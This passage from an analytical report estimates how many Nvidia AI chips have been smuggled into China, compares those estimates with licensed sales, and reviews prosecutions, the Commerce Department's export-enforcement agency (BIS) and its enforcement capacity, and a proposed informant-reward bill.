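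Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers need to hide servers from Malaysian officers but not from Chinese ones. At the price in the Los Angeles case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 91,000 H100s. But China generally records imports by where goods were made, so part of the gap could also come from Malaysian-made servers that companies sold through Hong Kong.

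The largest single allegation came in November 2026, when The Information reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, and linked Megaspeed to the network. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Megaspeed's known imports come to about 136,000 chips, so the network would have needed other suppliers too.

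At the other extreme, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only the chips it could find in documents. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the total.

| Estimate | Period | Result | Method | Weakest assumption |
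|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | Sellers × sales per seller | How much each seller sells |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | Projection from the CNAS figure | That 2024 is a good guide to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Average of a seller model and a model of known cases | The share of smuggling that comes to light |
| Epoch AI, trade data | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion gap | Chinese against Malaysian customs records | That smuggled AI servers explain the gap |
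| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | About $15 million | Procurement and shipping records | That the records name the chips |

### Why indictments and seizures don't scale up to a total

In principle the arithmetic is simple:

total = chips in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, although a note to the same report gives the top of the range as 60%. Epoch AI based this partly on estimates of how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

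The total from Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, is uncertain, and two cases make up almost 90% of it. The Super Micro entry, 141,000, counts all $2.5 billion worth of servers in the case, although prosecutors have specified only $510 million worth as reaching China. The Megaspeed entry, 111,000, is the H100-equivalent of roughly 50,000 chips, the difference between the 136,000 the company imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia catalogued at its sites. The missing chips may have gone to China or to a site Nvidia didn't see.

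The calculation below shows how much these choices matter. The lower row counts only $510 million for Super Micro and nothing for Megaspeed.

| Reading of the allegations | H100-equivalents in known cases | Total if 80% came to light | Total if 25% did | Total if 10% did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything reached China | 282,000 | 353,000 | 1.1 million | 2.8 million |
| Cautious reading | 59,000 | 74,000 | 236,000 | 590,000 |

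Epoch AI's model avoids the extremes by giving each case its own range of outcomes, but its result depends heavily on an assumed detection rate that cannot be determined from court records.

Known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. American prosecutors are more likely to find smugglers who buy from American sellers and leave emails and bank transfers behind. Cases may also overlap. The Financial Times found that traders in China had sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in three months of 2025, many in Super Micro servers, and some of those servers may be the ones in the New York indictment.

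The dollar figures don't measure the same thing either. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) totals four federal cases at about $974 million, mixing servers, attempted exports and wire payments. The Houston case contributes $160 million of that, but Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, counts 1,776 H100s that reached China, worth about $40 million at the price Alan Hsu paid Lenovo.

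Seizures are an even weaker basis for an estimate. Malaysian customs officers have seized just over $25 million worth of servers in at least five cases linked to one suspected network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1% of the $3.2 billion trade gap, but the gap covers earlier years and may have other causes, so the percentage doesn't show what share of smuggled servers officers catch.

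### Licensed sales in the same unit

The US approved far more AI chips for export to China than arrived there. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data for December 2025 through May 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Of those, 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

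Nvidia reported no H200 revenue from China in May, when Beijing was refusing to approve sales, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25. It has since stopped shipping them, according to Mathur (2026), *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why.

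If those chips were all H200s, $2.4 billion would have bought about 107,000 of them at the price Hsu paid for H100 boards (roughly $22,500 a chip), or about 68,000 at the per-chip price of complete servers in the Los Angeles case.

| Flow into China | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median | 2024 | 159,000 |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median | 2025 | 480,000 |
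| Legal imports of Nvidia's H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | About 220,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales | Quarter to October 25, 2026 | About 68,000–107,000 |
| Licenses approved, Nvidia and AMD | December 2025 to May 2026 | At least 879,000 |

Smuggling probably brought in more computing power than licensed sales in 2026. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, 189,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, is well above what Nvidia sold under license in its busiest quarter. Smuggling may have slowed since then, but at half the 2025 median it would still have brought in 240,000 H100-equivalents in a year.

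Licensing could easily reverse that order. Commerce approved more chips in six months than smugglers brought into China over two years, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Decisions in Washington and Beijing about legal sales could therefore change China's supply faster than enforcement can.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the computing power in China and 3% of the world's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including chips it rents abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would make the smuggled share just under a quarter. Chinese companies would have trouble replacing the smuggled chips because they get so few from Huawei and so few under license.

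Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are of little use because it won't support or repair them. Its spokesman John Rizzo added that smuggling is difficult and risky because data centers are so complex, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.

The argument has some force for a cluster of 10,000 chips, where failures happen constantly and one faulty part can interrupt a training run. It has less force for a university with eight chips. If one chip in ten failed each year and the owner could repair none of them, 73% would still work after three years.

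### What has happened to those charged

By Dennis's count, US prosecutors have charged eleven people in four cases since November 2025: four in Tampa, three in Houston, three in the Super Micro case, and Lui in the fourth. At least two, Hsu and Ting-Wei Sun, have pleaded guilty. Three have pleaded not guilty, and Steven Chang of Super Micro is still at large. Outlook India reported that Singapore's police have charged four people and four companies with defrauding server suppliers.

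Export violations carry up to 20 years in prison, but in June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China illegally (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The extra day makes a federal prisoner eligible for time off for good conduct, so the time served could be closer to ten months. This one case is weak evidence of what the organizer of a $300 million scheme would receive.

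Charges also come late. The table gives the time from the first shipment that prosecutors describe to the first charge or plea that followed.

| Case | First alleged shipment | Charge or plea | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 2023 | October 2026 | 34–45 |
| Super Micro | 2024 | March 2026 | 15–26 |
| Tampa | October 2024 | November 2025 | 13 |
| Houston | November 2024 | October 2025 (Hsu's plea) | 11 |
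| Keelung, Taiwan | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 |

The gap in the Tampa case would be longer if, as Maruccia reported, the operation began in 2023. Buyers in China could use the chips throughout these months. By the time prosecutors charged Lui, Nvidia had released two generations of chips newer than the H100s he allegedly shipped.

### Why punishment may weigh more than seizure

A smuggler can treat seizures as a cost of business, but prison is harder to build into the price, and the risk of it grows with each shipment. If every shipment has a chance e of exposing the scheme, the chance that at least one of n shipments does so is:

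chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A 2% chance of seizure adds only about 2% to the price, but a 2% chance of exposure per shipment gives a smuggler who sends 40 loads a 55% chance of being exposed. Shipments aren't really independent, and a careful smuggler may learn to lower the risk, but the risk still adds up for anyone who keeps shipping. Epoch AI defends its fairly high detection rate by arguing that catching a repeat offender once can reveal all the earlier deals. Federal prosecutors generally have at least five years to bring charges, so a shipment that went undetected in 2024 can still lead to prison in 2028.

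The suspected network in Malaysia fits this account, since losing a shipment evidently didn't stop it. Officers seized 72 of its servers, worth about $13 million, at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, and in October they found 30 more that they attribute to the same group. Officials had announced a summons for the company involved in the October shipment, but no arrests.

There is also some evidence that prosecutions affect the market. For example, B300 servers were in short supply after the Super Micro indictment. Epoch AI thinks that the breakup of several large operations may have reduced smuggling, though it has no measurement for 2026. Companies with a lot to lose have reacted more visibly, with Super Micro and Nvidia adopting new compliance measures.

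However, the Keelung group allegedly sent its first servers to China in January 2026, a month after the Justice Department announced the Houston case. That announcement came on the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026), which may have made the offense look less serious. Punishment also falls mostly on people whom American or allied police can arrest. A broker in Texas may give up after reading about Hsu, but a trader in Shenzhen breaks no Chinese law by reselling the chips and can look for another broker.

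### How thinly BIS is spread

Prosecutions can deter smugglers only if investigators find enough cases. Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2024 for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement across all dual-use goods. Servers worth $510 million, more than twice that budget, allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. In recent years the agency has had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad and has completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, many of them on goods unrelated to AI.

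The trade is very large by comparison. Nvidia's data-center business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 25, Mathur reported. At $500,000 per server, that is about 215,000 servers. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If that share held for these servers, about 60,000 a quarter would go to the rest of the world. BIS can check thousands of servers in one visit to a large site, but it needs to know which sites to visit.

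CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers combine several tactics and each makes the others harder to detect. It proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, which would report to BIS. This would add few officers, but more companies would risk losing business if they broke the rules.

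### Paying people to report smuggling

Another way to find more cases is to pay people who know about them. A tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse in the Houston case, and Sun allegedly thought he needed about 100 people to stage the Super Micro audit. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would offer informants 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects because of their information. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, sponsored the bill.

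According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an Indian news report, the bill would give BIS 120 days after enactment to open a secure channel for reports. BIS would have to begin investigating a credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would bar employers from dismissing or harassing workers who report violations, and a fund financed by export-control fines would pay informants' rewards.

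An informant could receive between $25 million and $76 million from a penalty like the $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay, more than most people could earn by keeping quiet. But the reward depends on how much the government collects. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, described Hsu's firm as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources," so reporting it might earn an informant little. The incentive is therefore strongest inside manufacturers and large distributors, which can pay fines. It may also be most useful there, because a smuggler usually has to get past or recruit someone at such a company.

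A warehouse worker in Thailand would have less reason to come forward. American rules against retaliation offer little protection there, and the worker may not know that the US government is interested in the boxes. Translating the offer and advertising it in the transit countries would cost BIS little compared with sending more officers.

The House had apparently not voted on the bill by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it, alone or as part of a larger package, before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
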